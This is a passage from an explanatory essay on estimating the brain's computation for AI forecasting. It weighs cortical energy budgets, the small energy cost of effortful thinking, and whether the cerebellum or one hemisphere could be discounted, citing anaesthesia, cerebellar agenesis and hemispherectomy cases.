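Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, applied the method to humans to estimate how often the brain's energy supply allows neurons to fire. Human cortical neurons have longer branches than rat neurons and more synapses, about 17,500 each by his count. He scaled up the 2001 energy figures and got 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP per spike, 3.3 times the rat figure. About half of that goes to currents at synapses, and a third goes to sending the spike along the axon. The pumps use 2.2 × 10⁹ of the total.

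For the supply side, Lennie started from scans showing that human cortex uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. One molecule of glucose yields about 30 ATP and the cortex weighs about 475 grams, so it has 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP to spend each minute. He then took off the other costs:

- The sodium pumps get half, or 1.7 × 10²¹. This comes from experiments with ouabain, a drug that stops the pumps and cuts energy use by about 50%.
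- Resting potentials in neurons and glia take 1.3 × 10²¹ of the pumps' share.
- That leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP per minute for spikes.

Dividing 3.9 × 10²⁰ by 2.2 × 10⁹ gives about 1.8 × 10¹¹ spikes a minute, or 3 × 10⁹ a second. Across 1.9 × 10¹⁰ cortical neurons, that averages 0.16 spikes per second each, or one every six seconds. If each spike reaches roughly 10⁴ synapses, the cortex has about 3 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second. This falls inside Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ but doesn't independently confirm it, since his firing rates are also based largely on the energy supply.

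The calculation needs one correction, because Lennie's energy figures predate the discovery that mammalian spikes use little energy. Replacing the factor of 4 with 1.24 reduces the energy used per spike by about 6 × 10⁸ ATP. This raises the sustainable firing rate to about 0.22 spikes per second and the number of synaptic events to about 4 × 10¹³. The change is small relative to the threefold error because synapses already accounted for the largest share of the energy used.

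The energy needed to maintain resting potentials matters much more. Lennie couldn't measure it in human cells, so he scaled up the rat figure by membrane area. The energy for spikes is what remains after subtracting 1.3 × 10²¹ from 1.7 × 10²¹, so a small percentage error in either number causes a much larger one in the result. If resting potentials take 10% less energy than he estimated, the energy left for spikes rises by a third, and if they take 20% more, it falls by two-thirds.

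Lennie tested the result by choosing values that would all raise the estimated firing rate. He assumed that synapses fail three times out of four instead of half the time, that more of each axon is insulated, that more glucose is available, and that the pumps use a larger share of it. The rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second, which is a useful upper limit on the average unless the method contains some larger mistake.

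The check is good at ruling out high firing rates. By Lennie's main estimate, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does if its neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, and more than the whole body does if they averaged 13. At Kurzweil's 200 spikes per second, the cortex would need roughly 160 times its normal energy.

Individual neurons can still fire fast. If a strong signal is ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, the available energy allows one cortical neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, provided the others stay silent. Active regions can also use more energy. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering display. By Lennie's energy estimates, that increase would support 0.8 spikes per second per neuron if the neurons had been silent in the dark.

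### What happens when the pumps stop

Lennie attributes only 13% of the cortex's energy use to spikes and their effects. But in a recent review, *The metabolic costs of cognition*, Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) attribute about 70% of the energy used by human grey matter to signalling, made up of 49% for synaptic transmission, 9% for spikes, 8% for calcium on the sending side of synapses and 4% for recycling transmitters. Resting potentials take 20% and housekeeping 11% (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). In white matter, signalling takes only 18%, while resting potentials take 58% and housekeeping 24%. White matter has few synapses but a lot of membrane to keep charged.

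These figures come from adding up estimates of the energy each process uses, so they depend on the list of processes being complete and each estimate being accurate. Blocking experiments avoid that problem by switching a process off and measuring how much the tissue's energy use falls. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) cites work in living animals which found that about 45% of baseline energy use continues when a drug stops the sodium pumps. It describes this as considerably more than is estimated or assumed in many models of brain energy use.

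The 45% covers only housekeeping, although it is usually labelled "non-signalling". The pumps also maintain the resting potential, so a drug that stops them eliminates the energy used for that as well as for signalling. If resting potentials take another 15% to 20%, as they do in the two budgets for grey matter, only 35% to 40% is left for signalling.

Engl and colleagues also tried to find out where the housekeeping energy goes. They placed an oxygen sensor in slices of hippocampus, a region involved in memory, from ten-day-old rats. Blocking spikes or synapses made no detectable difference to oxygen use, because resting slices hardly signal. Next they blocked one upkeep process at a time:

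- Stopping the turnover of actin, one of the protein scaffolds that give a cell its shape, cut oxygen use by 25%.
- Stopping the turnover of microtubules, another scaffold, cut it by 22%.
- Stopping the production of fats and proteins together cut it by 18%. Stopping protein production alone had no measurable effect.

Stopping the sodium pumps in the same kind of slice cut oxygen use by half, but only after the experimenters had removed calcium from the surrounding fluid. The four reductions also add up to 115%, so either some of them overlap or measurement error accounts for the excess. Blocking one process can evidently disturb others. This makes the 45% figure less reliable too, since a brain whose pumps have stopped is no longer doing its normal upkeep.

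Other estimates for the same processes are also uncertain. Estimates for actin turnover range from less than 1% of the brain's energy, in a theoretical model, to half of it, in an experiment on cultured neurons. That experiment also suppressed some of the neurons' signalling. Engl and colleagues' percentages apply to young, nearly silent tissue, and the same upkeep would be a smaller share of an awake brain's energy.

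### Putting the budgets on one basis

The table sorts the estimates into the same three categories, as percentages of all the energy the tissue uses.

| Estimate | Spikes and synapses | Resting potentials | Housekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent cerebral cortex (Howarth and colleagues) | 60 | 15 | 25 (assumed) |
| Rodent cerebellar cortex (Howarth and colleagues) | 28 | 34 | 38 |
| Human grey matter (Jamadar and colleagues) | 70 | 20 | 11 |
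| Human white matter (Jamadar and colleagues) | 18 | 58 | 24 |
| Human cortex (Lennie) | 13 | 38 | 49 |
| Living brain with pumps blocked (Engl and colleagues) | 55, including resting potentials | | 45 |

The estimates vary partly because white matter and cerebellum differ from cortex, and partly because studies classify the same costs differently. Howarth and colleagues count resting potentials as signalling, which makes their signalling share for rodent cortex 75%, compared with 60% in this table. Larios, Sullere and Gu (2025), in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, attribute 70% to 80% of the brain's energy use to maintaining resting potentials and cycling vesicles, the packets that hold transmitter. That fits the other budgets only if "maintaining resting potentials" includes restoring the ion balance after every signal, which is what most people mean by the cost of signalling.

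The two sides nearly agree on how much energy a synaptic signal uses, so that can't explain the gap between 13% and 70% for human cortex. Jamadar and colleagues give 1.58 × 10⁹ ATP per second for synaptic transmission by a neuron that fires once a second, and Lennie gives 1.2 × 10⁹ ATP for the synaptic currents from one spike. Multiplying the higher figure by Lennie's 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons gives 1.8 × 10²¹ ATP per minute, which is about half of his estimate of the energy available to the cortex and close to Jamadar and colleagues' 49%.

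The two budgets differ mainly in how much energy they assign to processes other than signaling. Lennie assigns 87% to resting potentials and housekeeping, which leaves enough for 0.16 spikes per second. Jamadar and colleagues assign about 31%, which leaves enough for about one. Lennie took his large housekeeping share from an experiment that blocked the pumps, whereas Jamadar and colleagues added up known processes. Such sums tend to be too low because nobody has a full list of the processes that keep cells alive. But blocking the pumps severely disrupts the brain, so Lennie's figure may be unreliable too. Scientific American reported a study, co-authored by the radiologist Wei Chen, that put housekeeping at a third of the energy budget, between the two estimates.

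A forecaster can use the energy check without settling this. At 10⁴ synapses per neuron, 0.16 spikes per second gives 3 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second, and one spike per second gives 2 × 10¹⁴. Reaching 10¹⁵, the top of the mechanistic range, would take about five spikes per second in every cortical neuron. Even with Lennie's most generous assumptions, at 3.1 spikes per second the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. The energy supply is therefore a good reason to doubt the highest counts of synaptic events. It doesn't help estimate how many FLOP are needed to reproduce each event, or how much a neuron computes between spikes.

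The firing rate assumed in the rodent budgets, four spikes a second, also does not apply to human cortex. Rat cortex can sustain that rate because it uses about three times as much glucose per gram as human cortex and needs less than a third as much energy per spike.

### Computing and communicating

All these budgets divide energy use by the cell's machinery, whereas William Levy and Victoria Calvert's 2021 paper, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divides it by purpose. The paper estimates that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. Both figures refer to energy delivered as ATP, and cells lose about half of the energy in glucose as heat while making ATP.

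They define computation narrowly. In their model, a neuron collects inputs until its voltage reaches the threshold for a spike, and the time this takes encodes an estimate of some quantity the inputs carry information about. Collecting and combining the inputs counts as computation, while sending the result to other neurons through spikes and transmitter release counts as communication.

Lennie's numbers allow a rough check of Levy and Calvert's. An ATP molecule delivers about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules in a cell, so at 0.16 spikes per second the synaptic currents in the whole cortex use about 0.3 watts. That is three times Levy and Calvert's figure, which is decent agreement for estimates of this kind. But by the same arithmetic, all the cortex's spikes and everything they cause use only about 0.5 watts, so spikes alone can't account for the 3.5 watts for communication. Most of that power probably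 goes to keeping long axons charged and in repair even when they aren't firing, which the other budgets count under resting potentials and housekeeping.

The ratio of 35 therefore depends heavily on which processes are counted as computation and which as communication. In Howarth and colleagues' budget for rodent cortex, receptors on the receiving side of synapses use more than twice as much energy as spikes. Counting the receptors as computation and the spikes as communication would reverse the ranking.

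Thought requires more than the 0.1 watts, because a neuron that combined its inputs but never passed on the result would contribute nothing to what the brain does. Counting only the 0.1 watts would make the brain look 200 times more efficient than its 20 watts suggest. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, commenting on the paper in the same journal, compared the brain's entire 20 watts with the 80 watts drawn by the computer he was typing on. That comparison is fair in at least one respect, because both totals include the energy used to move information around.

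In computers, too, moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times more. *Neuromorphic engineering* (2024) gives a factor of a thousand for loading a single byte from a separate memory chip. The ratio varies with the size of the numbers, the type of memory and the distance the data travel.

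The same is true of whole machines. At full speed, the supercomputer Frontier uses about 12 picojoules per FLOP, some 600 times the energy of the addition alone. Part of the difference arises because Frontier works with 64-bit numbers and also multiplies them, which takes more energy, but much of the rest is energy used to move data and run the machine. Someone who counts only 0.1 watts of the brain's 20 should likewise count only the energy the computer uses for arithmetic. The two reductions are broadly similar in size, so the comparison would not change much.

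Dendrites may also serve partly to reduce how much neurons need to communicate. Wu and colleagues took ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and gave its artificial neurons several branches, each of which applied its own threshold-like function before the neuron added up the results. They kept total computation fixed, so networks with more branches per neuron had fewer neurons. Networks with a quarter of the usual number of neurons recognised images about as well as the original and passed far fewer outputs from layer to layer. The branches added almost nothing to what a network of a given size could learn. These simulated dendrites are very simple and lack the slow chemistry that made Beniaguev's simulated neuron so hard to copy. But if real dendrites work similarly, their main benefit is that the brain has fewer signals to send, and their complexity is weaker evidence for a high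 estimate of the brain's computation.

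## Whether resting activity and maintenance should be subtracted

Energy budgets divide the brain's 20 watts by what its cells do, but the power can also be divided by what the person is doing. Effortful thinking raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%. One argument for subtracting resting activity is that the brain uses the other 95% whether or not the person is concentrating, so it is upkeep and has nothing to do with intelligence. A forecaster who accepted this argument would set the retained fraction at 0.05 and divide the brain compute estimate by 20.

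The premise has respectable support. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) presented the 5% as part of a growing understanding that most of the brain's work is maintenance. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault told the magazine, "There is this sentiment that the brain is for thinking", whereas most of its energy goes on managing the body and navigating a complicated environment. (Navigating a complicated environment is a good part of what people mean by intelligence, so even this version concedes something.)

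### Where the 5% comes from

Hans Berger, who introduced the recording of brain waves from the human scalp, suggested in 1929 that mental work adds only a little to what the cortex does all the time. Sokoloff, Mangold and colleagues (1955) tested this in *The Effect of Mental Arithmetic on Cerebral Circulation and Metabolism*. They measured the brain's oxygen use in thirteen young men, first at rest and then during fifteen minutes of mental arithmetic. They calculated blood flow from how quickly the brain took up inhaled nitrous oxide, then multiplied it by the difference in oxygen between the blood entering and leaving the brain. During the arithmetic, the men's brain waves shifted to a faster pattern, but their oxygen use did not change.

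The researchers considered the now-popular interpretation that the brain uses oxygen only to maintain itself and that thought uses none. They were drawn to it partly because their laboratory had found no drop in oxygen use during natural sleep. They also suggested that thinking might change how efficiently the brain uses energy, that increases in some areas might cancel decreases in others, or that the neurons involved might be too few for a crude whole-brain method to detect.

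Their own data give some reason to doubt that the method could detect a 5% effect. Before the arithmetic began, the resting men's brains used 4.0 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams per minute, 21% more than the 3.3 measured in a similar group of resting men who were not waiting for a test. The researchers suspected that anxiety caused the difference.

Later researchers used positron emission tomography (PET) to follow a radioactive glucose tracer in people's brains, and compared scans made during a task with scans made at rest. Functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, provides indirect evidence. *The restless brain* (Raichle, 2015) puts the increase in energy use during tasks at "often less than 5%" of the baseline. The neurologist Marcus Raichle traces this observation to Sokoloff and his colleague Seymour Kety. He had earlier named the large remainder the brain's "dark energy".

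The recent 5% figure comes from Jamadar and colleagues, who took it from a 2010 paper by Raichle. News coverage made it sound like a new result, but a forecaster should count the two as one estimate. *Consciousness as a Physical Process Caused by the Organization of Energy* provides some separate support, citing a calculation that conscious perception raises energy use in primate brains by less than 6%.

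Results from single experiments vary more. In *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025) found only a few whole-brain studies, with effects ranging from none to about 10%. For *Task-evoked deactivations*, Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026) scanned 22 healthy adults with an average age of 73. Whole-brain glucose use rose by 2.6% in one task and 8.0% in another, but neither increase was robust. In *Persistent resetting of the cerebral oxygen/glucose uptake ratio by brain activation*, Madsen, Hasselbalch and colleagues reported that a card-sorting test raised glucose use by 12% and left oxygen use unchanged.

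That last result matters because glucose use is not the same as energy use. Splitting a glucose molecule yields 2 ATP, and burning the products with oxygen yields another 28 to 30. If the card sorters' brains burned none of the extra glucose, their ATP supply rose by less than 1%. *Nonoxidative glucose consumption during focal physiologic neural activity*, a 1988 PET study, reports that neural activity raised local glucose uptake by 51% but oxygen use by only 5%, which implies about a tenth more ATP. *Where Is the Oxygen?*, a December 2025 review, disputes that active tissue leaves so much glucose unburned. If it is right, the energy increases are closer to the glucose figures. Five percent is a fair middle value for the increase in the brain's energy use, which could be anywhere from nearly zero to 12%.

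PET has other limits. The tracer shows only the first steps of glucose use, so it doesn't show what the cell did with the energy. The traditional method gives one value per scan, and Blazey and colleagues had to scan rest and each task on separate days. A newer method infuses the tracer continuously and can follow changes within a minute, but its results depend on how the analyst models the baseline, and researchers haven't agreed on how to do that. Most importantly, no scanner of this kind can distinguish one computation from another. If a person switched from daydreaming to algebra and the same number of neurons fired at the same rates, the scan would show no change in energy use.

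### A marginal cost is not a share

The 5% is the extra energy the brain uses when a task begins, whereas the retained fraction is a share of the total. The two can differ greatly. For example, a standard language model performs about the same number of FLOP for each token (the unit of text, often part of a word, that it reads or writes), whether the text is a proof or small talk. If two passages are the same length, the harder one therefore takes almost no extra computation. The reasoning behind the 95% discount would imply that almost none of the model's computation matters to its ability, yet the model could produce neither passage without that computation.

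The comparison also wrongly treats rest as the absence of thought. As Sokoloff and colleagues acknowledged in 1955, nobody who is awake can keep the mind completely inactive. A person lying in a scanner with nothing to do might remember last week or plan dinner. Such thoughts draw on memory, language and imagination, which an AI as able as a person would also need, so subtracting resting activity from activity during a task removes some of the thinking along with the maintenance.

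Subtracting the brain's energy use under anaesthesia, rather than at rest, attributes a much larger share to the task. *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness* (Chen and Zhang, 2021) reports that general anaesthesia typically lowers the whole brain's glucose use by 55%. If the brain uses 100 units at rest, it uses 105 during a task and 45 under anaesthesia. The task therefore takes 60 units more than anaesthesia, or 57% of the 105. Both this figure and the 5% come from subtracting a baseline, and neither is the retained fraction.

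Those who favor counting baseline activity often add that tasks reduce activity in some regions while raising it in others, so the net change understates the total change. In 1997 Gordon Shulman and colleagues pooled nine PET studies with 134 subjects and found that a set of regions, now known as the default mode network, became less active during a wide variety of demanding tasks. Jamadar and colleagues describe the pattern as an exchange of metabolic demand between regions.

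The newest evidence weakens that argument. Blazey and colleagues found that the blood-oxygen signal fell in the default mode network during tasks, as expected, but glucose use did not. Glucose use rose in the posterior cingulate cortex, a central part of the network. Decreases appeared only when the researchers scaled each scan to its whole-brain average, which makes a region that rises less than average appear to fall. Other groups have found glucose use in this region falling in some tasks and rising in others, so this study of 22 older adults doesn't settle the question. But the case against the 95% discount doesn't depend on offsetting decreases, because a 25% increase in a fifth of the brain is a 5% increase in the whole.

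### Keeping cells alive and staying active

"Maintenance" can mean either housekeeping or baseline activity, the neural activity that continues when a person has no assigned task. Raichle reports estimates that 60% to 80% of the brain's energy goes to signalling driven by spikes, and most of that signalling continues at rest. He advises caution because the estimates leave out inhibitory neurons and support cells and probably understate the energy used to rebuild the cell's parts. Much of the cortex's continuing electrical activity also consists of voltage changes too small to cause a spike. The caution is justified, since energy budgets for human cortex give signalling a share ranging from 13% to 70%.

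Anaesthesia gives a rough upper limit on the energy neurons need to stay alive, because they survive on the 45% of the brain's normal energy use that remains. This is hard to reconcile with Lennie's budget, in which resting potentials and housekeeping take 87% of the cortex's energy. Unless anaesthetics also slow the upkeep of cells, about half of the brain's energy supports activity that its cells can survive without, at least for the length of an operation.

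Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate assigns no FLOP to housekeeping such as making proteins, so housekeeping should not be subtracted from the total. The estimate does include baseline spikes, because they are part of the average firing rates it uses. A forecaster could legitimately subtract those spikes if they contributed nothing to ability.

### What baseline activity does

Raichle bases his main argument for prediction on how little visual information reaches the cortex. About 10¹⁰ bits reach the retina each second, 10⁶ leave it through the optic nerve, and 10⁴ arrive at the input layer of the primary visual cortex. Fewer than 10% of the synapses in that layer carry incoming visual information. Since people see a detailed and stable world, he infers that the brain's own continuing activity supplies much of what they see by predicting sensory input. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't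 show that all the other synapses in that layer are used for prediction.

Recordings give more direct evidence that baseline activity has content. In experiments on cats that began in the 1990s, spontaneous activity in the visual cortex was as large as the activity that images produced. At times it formed the same pattern across the cortex that vertical lines produced. But the published maps came from anaesthetised cats, so the patterns may reflect how the circuits are wired more than what they were computing. In humans, too, coordinated fluctuations between distant regions persist in sleep and under anaesthesia. Raichle concludes that these fluctuations probably don't mainly reflect daydreaming.

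Some baseline activity seems to serve memory. Jamadar and colleagues list memory consolidation, which makes new memories last, among what the brain does when no task demands attention. Raichle reports that 12% to 15% of the resting brain's glucose goes through a pathway that makes little ATP but supplies material for building cell parts. Genes for forming synapses are also more active in the regions that use this pathway most. But the hippocampus, which is central to memory, uses it relatively little.

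Consolidation is a form of learning, so a forecaster can subtract it from the FLOP/s needed to run a finished system, as long as they include it in the FLOP needed to train one.

Keeping the brain ready to respond would explain why tasks add so little to its energy use. Jamadar and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that background activity lets local computation rise quickly with modest extra energy. A much quieter brain would use less energy at rest but be slow to start on a task. Consistent with this, one combined PET and MRI study found that the largest reorganisation came when people went from rest to the easy version of a task, and that harder versions added little.

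According to Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, neurons in the visual cortex fire as many spikes in food-deprived mice as in well-fed ones. The hungry mice save energy by holding their neurons' resting potentials less steady, even though this makes their vision less precise. This suggests that baseline firing matters to the brain, since cutting it would be an obvious way to save energy if it were waste.

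### What still favours some discount

Brains continuously track and adjust temperature, blood glucose, heart rate and breathing. An AI without a body doesn't need to do this, so a forecaster can fairly subtract the activity that does only this. But it's hard to know how much to subtract, because researchers don't know precisely how the brain divides its baseline energy, Quanta Magazine reports. Theriault guesses that most of it goes to prediction, because a brain that models its surroundings can send resources around the body before they run short. If he is right, body management and general intelligence share much of the same machinery, so a forecaster can't subtract one without the other.

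Some spikes may serve only to protect the cell. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite 2023 work suggesting that neurons fire spontaneously to stop toxic by-products of their energy supply from building up, a problem chips don't have. Staying ready might also take less energy in a machine, since a processor can go from idle to full speed almost at once.

Other activity reflects the state of the animal. Treviño, Arias-Carrión and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroscience of Behavior*, describe responses in sensory cortex that vary with arousal, posture and facial movements. This variation seems a reasonable candidate for removal. But they also describe planning activity that runs for hundreds of milliseconds before a movement, in patterns that don't reach the muscles, and activity that represents several possible actions before the animal picks one. This activity would seem purposeless to an experimenter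 who recorded only behaviour.

Much of the brain's baseline activity has no demonstrated cognitive role. But most neuroscience experiments give the subject a task, so they were unlikely to find one. This gap in the evidence is a reason to consider a wide range for the fraction of baseline activity to retain, and it doesn't support any particular low fraction.

### Whether thinking costs energy at all

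Two papers published in late 2025 seem to disagree about the basic fact. In *Metabolic considerations for cognitive modeling*, Haueis and Colaço (2025) argue that metabolism limits which computations a brain can perform, and that researchers should reject models of the mind that exceed those limits. In Bielefeld University's press release *Thinking Takes Energy* (2025), Philipp Haueis said that the energy used in thinking helps explain why attention is limited.

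Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka hold that most thinking uses hardly any extra energy. Reading in a chair takes little or no more energy than just sitting in it. Professional chess players measured during a laboratory match did not use significantly more energy than at rest, despite a popular story that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day at tournaments. If thinking adds five percent to the brain's 20 watts, the increase is one watt, or less than one kilocalorie an hour.

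Most of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish the brain's average energy use from the extra energy a task requires. Haueis and Colaço consider total energy use, which limits what a brain can be. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka consider the extra energy, and they accept that evolution has made the brain's wiring and firing highly efficient. They also accept that some thinking uses more energy, especially learning a new skill, though energy use can fall back to baseline after training.

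Researchers still disagree about why mental effort is tiring. If concentrating uses almost no extra energy, a shortage of energy is a poor explanation. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka point out that an early finding that glucose restores mental performance failed to replicate. They prefer other explanations, such as a build-up of glutamate in the prefrontal cortex after long mental work. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey defends the energy account in Quanta Magazine, arguing that an extra 5% over 20 days adds up to a full day of the brain's energy use, which could have mattered to ancestors who were short of food. Otto (2026) finds no consensus on why effort feels unpleasant.

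A forecaster can proceed before this question is settled. If thinking takes little extra energy because the brain's machinery is already running, then an AI has to match that machinery.

### A test for claims of this kind

Three questions expose most of the mistakes in proposals to subtract part of the brain.

1. **Does the claim concern energy or operations?** A brain compute estimate is a count of operations, so a discount has to remove spikes, synaptic events or computation inside neurons. Showing that a process uses energy isn't enough.
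2. **Does it concern an average or a marginal cost?** A difference between two states of a working brain is marginal, and it gives no share of the total. The 5% finding fails here.
3. **What happens to ability when something suppresses the activity?** If performance stays the same across a wide range of tasks, the activity is a good candidate for removal.

Surgical anaesthesia lowers the cortex's energy use to about half, as *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes, and patients stop responding to questions and physical stimuli. The brain therefore couldn't lose just any 95% of its activity and still think. But anaesthesia suppresses useful and useless activity together, so it can't show that the whole missing half was necessary. The size of the drop is also a poor guide to what a person can still do. *Foundations of Human Consciousness*,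 which covers 39 people given one of two anaesthetics, reports that blood flow had already fallen at sedative doses and that the overall reduction did not indicate whether someone was still responsive.

A better experiment would silence one kind of activity and leave the rest alone. This would be difficult with the proposed protective spikes. They are operations and contribute to the average firing rate, so the claim that they are irrelevant passes the first two questions. But if neurons need those spikes to stay healthy, silencing them would damage the brain whether or not they help it think. The evidence would have to come from a simulated network, where removing the spikes can't poison any cells.

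## Whether movement, sensation and the cerebellum should be subtracted

A forecaster can also try to subtract whole brain regions or functions. An AI that writes software doesn't have to keep its balance, so it seems fair to leave out the tissue that handles balance. This subtraction removes spikes and synapses that the brain compute estimate counted, which a discount for upkeep does not.

Whether these regions should be subtracted depends first on which tasks the AI must perform. Carlsmith's estimate covers any task the human brain can perform, including the brain's part of tasks that also need a body. He doesn't investigate whether such tasks need the whole brain. Paul Christiano, one of his advisers, expected that at least some of them use most of the brain's resources, and that the brain performs those about as efficiently as possible. If Christiano is right, no regions should be subtracted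 when estimating the computation needed for an AI that has to do everything people do.

More of the brain could be subtracted if the AI only had to match humans on a narrower set of tasks. Carlsmith's examples are all desk work, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. But he also reports that neuroscientists don't know what most circuits do, apart from those close to the senses and the muscles, so nobody can identify all the parts of the brain that a software engineer never uses.

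### Neurons, synapses and energy

The cerebellum is the obvious candidate for subtraction because of its role in movement. It holds about 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, while the cerebral cortex holds about 16 billion. A forecaster who counted by neurons and removed the cerebellum would set the retained fraction at about 0.2.

These counts are uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages for the cortex run from 10 to 21 billion neurons, with twofold differences between individuals. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questioned the whole-brain total, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended it. For a forecast, whether neurons are the right thing to count matters much more than the exact number.

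The cerebellum has only 5% to 7% of the excitatory synapses in the cerebellum and cortex combined. Nearly all its neurons are granule cells, and each of these receives only four or five excitatory inputs, according to *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*. That makes about 0.3 trillion synapses on granule cells. Each of the roughly 15 million Purkinje cells has 300,000 to 500,000 synapses, according to Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025) in *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, which adds 4.5 to 7.5 trillion. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* puts the cortex at around 100 trillion. Even the older guess of a million synapses per Purkinje cell, which Masoli and colleagues regard as disproven, would raise the cerebellum's share only to 13%.

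Energy use is a third way to measure the cerebellum's share of the brain. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, divided each region's glucose use by its number of neurons in six species of rodents and primates, and found that a cortical neuron uses nearly 20 times as much as a cerebellar one. At her average of 0.87 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles a minute per cerebellar neuron, 70 billion of them use about 61 of the human brain's 468 micromoles a minute, or 13%. That is plausible, since the cerebellum makes up 10% to 14% of the brain's mass in most mammals. Granule cells may use so little partly because, as *Beyond synaptic plasticity* suggests, perhaps only 1% of them are active at any moment.

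So removing the cerebellum leaves 20%, 87% or about 94% of the brain, depending on what is counted. The mechanistic estimate counts both neurons and synapses, so the 20% figure applies to its neurons and the 94% figure to its synapses. In its middle case, synapses account for 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and neurons for 1.3 × 10¹⁵. Subtracting 6% of the first and 80% of the second leaves 1.1 × 10¹⁵, half of the original total. The low and high cases also leave about half, as does Byrnes's guess for smell and similar processing, though he reached it differently.

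The cerebellum makes up half of the estimate partly because every granule cell was assigned 13,000 FLOP/s, as much as a cortical neuron with thousands of inputs. A granule cell has only five inputs, so a program could surely imitate it with less computation. If a forecaster assigns less to granule cells from the start, the total is smaller, and removing the cerebellum reduces it by only about 5% to 10%.

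### People born without a cerebellum

A few people grow up with no cerebellum or almost none. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea, and whose scans showed no trace of a cerebellum. She didn't stand unaided until she was four, speak intelligibly until six or walk until seven, and her walking was always unsteady. She never went to school. She was married with a daughter, and her doctors judged her mental impairment mild.

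IQ scores are available for other cases. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) tracks a girl with only fragments of a cerebellum over ten years. Her IQ was 73 at age five, 65 at eight, 71 at eleven and 52 at fifteen. *Cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome* reports scores of 67, 53 and 59 for three patients with Joubert syndrome, in which the cerebellum is malformed from birth. *An Adult Case of Poretti-Boltshauser Syndrome Diagnosed by Medical Checkup* describes a 65-year-old Japanese woman with an IQ of 70, whose malformation was found at a medical check-up. She had finished junior high school and worked in factories.

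Most of these people had other problems too, so their scores may not be due only to the missing cerebellum. The girl's cortex had folded abnormally in areas important for language. She also had epilepsy and rare variants of a gene that researchers have linked to psychiatric illness. By fifteen she was taking antipsychotic drugs, and she cooperated poorly with the tests. A child who can't walk until seven and never goes to school also misses much ordinary learning, regardless of what her cerebellum would have contributed to thought.

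Outcomes vary widely. Costanzo and colleagues cite a man of 22 who had trouble moving but typical mental development, and a woman of 58 with almost no cerebellum and no intellectual disability. They also cite people with poor planning, attention and language. Many patients die young, and ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing* notes that most known individuals with complete agenesis are infants or children with severe impairment. The adults described in journals, and then in newspapers, are those who did unusually well.

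Forecasters use cases of people born without a cerebellum in two arguments. One is that the cerebellum contributes nothing to thought in an ordinary adult. The cases can't support this, because other tissue may take over the cerebellum's functions when a brain develops without one. *Extraordinary Brain* reports that Yu's team thought this had happened in their patient and attributed it to the plasticity of the young brain.

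The other argument is about sufficiency, and reorganisation doesn't weaken it, because a forecaster wants to know how much machinery is enough, however the remaining tissue came to do the job. One person without a cerebellum who could do everything on the target list would prove that the rest of the brain suffices, so selective reporting also matters less here. But that person would have to pass thorough tests of demanding work, and "no intellectual disability" is a much lower bar than reviewing papers for *Nature*. The 22-year-old man comes closest among these cases, and his case makes a modest discount for the cerebellum reasonable when the target is desk work.

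### Half a cortex, and smaller injuries

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy. Scientific American's *Do You Need Only Half Your Brain?* reports that they have done this hundreds of times, causing some physical disability but no apparent effect on personality or memory. Battro's *Half a Brain is Enough* describes Nico, who lost his right hemisphere at three and did well at school.

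"No apparent effect" is too generous a description of life after a childhood hemispherectomy. ZME Science's *As children these people literally lost half their brains* reports that patients in a University of Pittsburgh study recognised faces and words about 10% less well than other people. Grens's *Missing Brain Hemisphere Tied to Fortified Neural Networks* describes scans of six adults who had the operation as children. The connections between their brain networks were stronger than in people with both hemispheres, which may be how they kept their language and reasoning. CTV News's *Brain capable of compensating after one half removed* reports that the researchers who did the scans said they were studying people with "optimal outcomes".

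The comparison also usually uses the wrong baseline. The hemisphere that surgeons remove is already badly diseased and may have been disrupting the healthy one for years. Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues followed 71 children through the operation and reported in 2004 that IQ typically changed little. The diseased hemisphere was therefore contributing little by the time it was removed, so the result doesn't show how much a healthy one contributes.

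If the optimists are right that half a cortex is enough for every intellectual task, the estimate falls by a factor of two. Carlsmith notes that brain size varies by up to twofold among normal adults, and he treats them all as roughly equivalent. Even this largest discount is small compared with his range for the brain's computation, which spans four orders of magnitude.

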